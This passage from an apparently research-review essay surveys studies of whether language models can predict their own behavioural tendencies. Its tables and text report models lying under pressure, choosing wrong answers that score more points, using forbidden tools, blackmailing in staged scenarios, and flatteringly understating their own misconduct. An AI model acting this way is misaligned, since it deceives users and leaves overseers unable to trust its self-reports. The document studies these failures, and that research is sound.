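In all these studies, researchers ran the experiments and the models learned the results. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski has the system run the experiments itself. It switches off some of its components, measures how much its output changes, and fits a predictor to the results. The predictor then has to forecast the effect of switching off combinations that the system hasn't tried.

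Tomaszewski built a small network of 24 components whose roles he knew but the predictor did not. Some pairs were redundant, so that either component could do the job alone, and others worked only together. If C is the change in output, the interaction between components i and j is

J = C(both off) − C(i off) − C(j off)

Suppose that switching off either of two redundant components changes the output by 0.01, but switching off both changes it by 0.50. J is then 0.48. If two components work only together, switching off either one changes the output as much as switching off both. If that change is 0.30, J is −0.30. A list of each component's individual importance would miss both relationships.

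The system tried every component on its own and then a limited number of pairs. As the number of pairs rose from 4 to 56, out of 276 possible, the average error on untried combinations fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148, and the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of effects rose from 0.629 to 0.883. These figures are averages over 30 versions of the network. When Tomaszewski shuffled the results among the pairs as a control, the error was more than five times as large.

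The predictor identified redundant pairs well, but not pairs whose members work only together. Using the predictor's forecasts to choose a change to the network worked better than choosing at random, but not significantly better than remembering the measured effects. In an image classifier, choosing repairs based on what the system had learned worked no better than testing the same number of repairs directly.

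Unlike many forecasts by language models, this self-model is about the network itself, because every data point comes from altering the network and observing the result. But it involves no privileged access, since the predictor learns from a table of experiments that an outsider could use to fit the same predictor. It also isn't emergent, because Tomaszewski supplied both the experiments and the target.

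## Predicting one's own tendencies across many situations

A language model can forecast its answer to one prompt with the same weights that would produce the answer. A behavioural tendency is harder to forecast. Take the rate at which a model abandons a correct answer about law when the user disagrees. The rate is an average over situations,

R = (1/N) Σ p(s_i)

where p(s_i) is the probability that the model gives in in situation s_i and N is the number of situations. To work this out by self-simulation, the model would have to think of many legal questions, simulate an answer, a challenge and a second answer for each, and average the results. No single run of the network does this.

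Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that this is why training can teach a model to forecast single answers but hardly improves its forecasts of rates. The network already computes a single answer, so training only has to connect that information to the report. A rate isn't in the activations of any one run, so training can only add a separate fact for the model to memorise. Their hypothesis may have exceptions. If fine-tuning pushes a model towards risk on every prompt, the push is also present when someone asks the model about risk. But it would indicate at most that the model takes many risks, not where it takes more or fewer.

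### Taking the self out of the question

Blandfort and Pawar measured how twelve models behaved in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict the results. Six were small or mid-sized. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each counted once without reasoning and once with a little reasoning.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the pushback evaluation, a condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer in that subject. The researchers correlated each model's predicted rates with its measured rates across the conditions. A high correlation means the model predicts higher rates for the subjects where it gives up correct answers more often. A model that predicts the same rate everywhere scores zero, even if that rate is right on average.

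Measurement error limits these correlations. If a model's true rate in a subject is 30 per cent, a sample of 20 questions will typically miss it by about 10 points. If the true rates also vary between subjects by about 10 points, half of the variation in the measurements is noise, and even a perfect forecaster would reach a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this noise ceiling for every model and evaluation by simulating repeated measurements, and excluded cases where it fell below 0.71. They also excluded cases where a model never showed the behaviour, which left 93 of the 108 combinations. For these, the results were:

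| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with measured behaviour | Median share of the noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation; model asked about itself | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Same description; asked about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 | 0.16 |
| Exact test items; model asked about itself | +0.24 | 0.27 |
| Exact test items; asked about capable AI agents in general | +0.28 | 0.36 |
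| Exact test items; average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 | 0.47 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | 0.69 |

Seeing the exact items improves the predictions, but making the question about the model itself doesn't. In the generic-subject control, where the question was about AI agents in general, the predictions were at least as good, and the difference of about 0.03 is within the margin of error.

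A weakness of this control is that a model might simulate itself no matter whom the question is about, in which case the generic question would also benefit from self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar saw signs of this in preliminary data. When models predicted how well another, named model would do on knowledge questions, their predictions fit their own performance (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21).

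The +0.35 for other models' answers is also weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because averaging several models' answers removes some of their individual errors. One model's answers could reflect self-knowledge and still score lower than that average.

A fairer comparison, which avoids both weaknesses, is whether a model's answers about itself fit its own behaviour better than they fit the behaviour of other models. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with that of other models, so they can reflect very little self-knowledge.

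How much there was to know about a particular model differed greatly between evaluations. The table gives the correlations for predictions from the exact items, with other models' measured behaviour for comparison:

| What the evaluation measures | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an applicant's demographics on decisions such as loans | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
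| Correct answers to knowledge questions | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
| Giving up a correct answer under pushback | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.89 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| Breaking an airline's rules as its service agent | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Passing an airline customer on to a human | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
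| Lying under pressure | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die in staged scenarios | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.30 |

If r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and that of the others, and c is the noise ceiling, then the share of reliable variation that is specific to the model is roughly

1 − (r/c)²

The share of variation specific to the model was about 4 per cent for knowledge questions, since all models do poorly on the same subjects, so that evaluation can't reveal much self-knowledge. It was about 97 per cent for breaking the airline's rules, but that evaluation had only seven test conditions, and the models saw only the opening of a long interaction. The evaluation of demographic bias is more informative, because it involves a single yes-or-no decision and the share was about three-quarters. Even there, asking about the model itself gave no advantage.

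The difficulty of averaging can't explain the weak results with the exact items, because the researchers asked about each item separately and calculated the averages themselves. But most of the evaluations involve several steps, which a model may be unable to simulate before it replies.

One small signal remained after Blandfort and Pawar removed the part of each model's behaviour that the other models' behaviour could predict. With the exact items, the models' answers about themselves had a partial correlation of +0.12 with the rest of their behaviour (95 per cent confidence interval +0.05 to +0.20). The correlation came mainly from the evaluations of pushback and demographic bias. It could reflect self-knowledge, but it could also reflect anything else in the items that affects behaviour and that the average of the other models misses.

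The study detected no advantage for frontier models over smaller ones. On the four evaluations suited to the comparison, the correlation between direct self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for frontier models, though a modest improvement is possible because the confidence interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17. With the exact items, the correlations were +0.36 for frontier models and +0.32 for smaller ones. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to give more accurate self-reports (r = +0.48), but with so few models this could easily be chance.

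### A flattering bias

Models predicted better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. The difference was 9 points when they saw the exact items. On knowledge questions, where a high rate is good, models that saw only a description predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves.

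The bias grew when the question made the misconduct more explicit. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at first predicted that it would choose the higher-scoring wrong answer 75 per cent of the time on average, but its prediction fell to zero once the question stated what the researchers were measuring.

Models might have accurate information about their misconduct and withhold it. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. They gave the six smaller models lists of behaviours and asked only how many they would show. By comparing answers for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour, they could infer how often a model predicted it would show that behaviour, without the model having to admit to it. The inferred rates had no correlation with the measured ones, so at least in this test, the models that denied misconduct weren't withholding accurate predictions.

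Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking models about AI agents in general rather than about themselves, which gives similar information with less bias. When models were given only a description, this reduced the average understatement from 19 to 7 points. But the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction, rose slightly from 25 to 27 points, because some generic predictions were far too high. For example, they overstated by 31 points how often models choose wrong answers that earn a higher score, while the models' predictions about themselves were 2 points too low. Asking the generic question therefore reduces the risk of false reassurance but doesn't make the predicted rates more accurate.

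### Training moves the target

If models don't have information about their own tendencies, developers could try to train it in. But a model's self-reports and its behaviour depend on the same weights, so training the reports can change the behaviour.

Suppose a model gives in to 40 per cent of challenges, and its developer trains it to report that rate. If the training also lowers the rate to 30 per cent, the model's report is accurate only for its behaviour before training. The developer could go back to the original model and train it to report 30 per cent, but that training might change the rate to something other than 30 per cent.

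Let F(x) be the rate at which the model acts after training to report the rate x. The report is accurate only at a fixed point, where F(x) = x. Suppose F is a straight line through the invented numbers:

F(x) = 30 + s(x − 40)

The slope s is how many points the behaviour moves for each extra point in the number taught. If each round starts from the original model and uses the rate measured after the last round, the outcome depends on s:

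| Slope s | Measured rate, starting before training (per cent) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40, 30, 30 | Report is accurate after the second round |
| 0.5 | 40, 30, 25, 22.5, … | Settles at 20 |
| −0.5 | 40, 30, 35, 32.5, … | Settles at about 33.3 |
| −1 | 40, 30, 40, 30, … | Never settles |
| −1.5 | 40, 30, 45, 22.5, … | Swings more and more widely |

Each change is s times the previous one, so the rounds converge if s is between −1 and 1. If F is a curve, they still converge if its slope stays safely within these limits everywhere. Training can change behaviour a lot without preventing convergence, as long as the change is about the same whatever number the developer teaches. If F has no jumps, there must be a rate that is accurate once taught, because F stays between 0 and 100 per cent, but repeated training may not reach it.

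Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round, so their experiment doesn't show which case applies to real models. They trained four models to predict how many out of 100 questions of a given kind they would answer with "yes", using each model's own measured rates as the correct answers. They then tested how well the models predicted one tendency: how much more often they endorsed a behaviour when that meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". Training shifted this tendency by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B, 12 in Qwen2.5-72B, and 4 or 5 in the other two.

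Qwen's forecasts correlated more strongly with its behaviour before training (0.95) than after it (0.85), which is the expected problem. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama, whose behaviour changed most, also partly described its old behaviour, but its forecasts matched its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old (0.74). Correlations also miss the kind of error in the invented example, because they don't change if every rate falls by the same amount. It is therefore unclear how serious the problem is in practice.

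The gains were also narrow. Training Llama to predict properties of its single answers, with Binder and colleagues' method, raised its accuracy on new prompts from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the correlation between its self-reported and measured tendencies rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. Some apparent gains in self-knowledge came from the model becoming more like other models. After Gemma-4-31B was trained on its own rates, the correlation between its predicted and actual demographic bias rose by 0.41. But the correlation between its actual bias and the other models' average also rose, by 0.12, although that average contains no information from Gemma.

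One way around the problem might be to leave the acting model unchanged and turn on an add-on, like Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter, only while the model answers questions about itself. The behaviour it describes would then stay the same. Nobody seems to have tried this for predicting how often a model behaves in a given way.

### Would ordinary training teach it?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that we shouldn't expect language models to know much about their own tendencies. They give three reasons. A model's pretraining text can't contain records of its behaviour, because the model doesn't exist yet. Post-training rewards good answers but gives little reward for predicting its own behaviour. After training, the model doesn't remember past conversations, so it can't learn from them. People do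 have years of experience of their own behaviour, but in an experiment that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite, people's answers to hypothetical moral dilemmas didn't predict their choices in a real one.

They accept that models can learn to predict simple properties of their answers and describe some habits they were fine-tuned into, and that abilities sometimes emerge without explicit training. But they consider it much harder to predict how a model would act as an agent, with tools, memory and many steps. A short description of a scenario fits many real situations, so the model would have to simulate its behaviour in a representative sample of them. Such a sample would be most likely to miss the rare cases that matter most for safety.

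The argument fits Blandfort and Pawar's results, since the knowledge they found was of how AI assistants generally behave. Pretraining text would teach a model this, because it contains a great deal about AI assistants, including earlier ones.

But a network can learn about itself without a direct reward if that knowledge helps with its main task. The drone controller in *RAPTOR* came to represent the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio without a training target for it, because flying well depended on it. Knowing its own tendencies would rarely help a language model write a single reply, but on a long programming task, an agent that could tell which kinds of code it tends to get wrong would know what to check most carefully. Reinforcement learning on such tasks could reward that knowledge indirectly. If so, self-prediction should improve first for the agent's errors on these tasks, and much less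 for lying or blackmail, where accurate predictions don't increase the reward.

### When stated preferences predict behaviour

Some studies have found that models' descriptions of themselves predict their behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models which organisation they preferred in every pair from a list of 72, and used the answers to rank the organisations. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models which organisation a user should donate to. This advice produced nearly the same ranking, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused more often to give donation advice about organisations they liked less (correlations from 0.57 to 0.83).

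The link was much weaker when the models had to perform a task. Slama and colleagues told them that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a particular organisation. Two models did slightly better for organisations they preferred, one tended to do worse, and two showed no clear difference. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose only from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred organisations to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred. On longer tasks with tools, preferences made no detectable difference, but the test used only ten organisations and could have missed a small effect. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, reports that models' persistence in an agentic task depends on who will receive the donation, so persistence may reveal preferences that the final score doesn't.

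The strong result on advice is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's weak ones. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are almost the same question, and a model can answer both from one assessment of the two organisations, without predicting how often it will do something. The study also had no generic control. If all five models liked the same organisations, another model's stated preferences might predict a model's advice as well as its own do.

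Stated preferences predict choices less well when the questions are less alike. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the preferences models expressed in dedicated questions with their choices in three social dilemmas, games in which self-interest conflicts with the common good. When the models were not told to play a character, their answers suggested more concern for other people and the environment than their choices in the games did. This resembles the flattering bias, although here the models stated their priorities instead of predicting how often they would behave a certain way.

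A model's stated intentions can also come true because it reads them before it acts. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, eleven models answered questions about their intentions and attitudes in a specific task, then did the task in the same conversation. Across three tasks testing honesty, risk-taking and giving in to social pressure, the average correlation between answers and behaviour was +0.40, similar to that in people. Broad personality questionnaires predicted almost nothing. When the models did the task in a new conversation, the correlation for social pressure collapsed.

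That pattern suggests that the models were following their earlier answers, much as the Sokoban agent follows its route. Such answers can still be useful, because committing itself in writing may make an agent more predictable. But they don't show how the model behaves when nobody has asked it beforehand.

### Giving a model its own record

A model that can't work out its own tendencies could use measurements of them instead. Blandfort and Pawar showed models their measured rates in some conditions and had them predict their rates in the others. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was +0.19, compared with +0.04 when the models had only a description.

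The benefit came from the record, not from any special ability to interpret it. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached +0.28 with the same records. In a further test on the preliminary data, six models each read the records of all six and predicted about as well from their own record (+0.24) as from another model's (+0.25).

Giving a model its track record may still be worthwhile even if an outsider can read it just as well, because the outsider is rarely there when the model has to decide whether to double-check an answer or hand a task to a person. A record the model can consult at that moment would be a self-model supplied by its designers, and the model wouldn't need privileged access to benefit from it.

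Such a record is useful only if it covers similar situations. Records helped most with choosing wrong answers for points (+0.44) and with pushback (+0.38), but not at all with demographic bias (−0.16). They also go out of date whenever the developer retrains the model.

Reading a record might change the behaviour it describes. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* found that models asked to evaluate a way of behaving tended to adopt it without being told to. A model that reads that it gives in to 40 per cent of challenges might continue the pattern or try to correct it. Blandfort and Pawar's experiment couldn't detect either effect, because the models that read a record only made predictions and the researchers had measured their behaviour separately.
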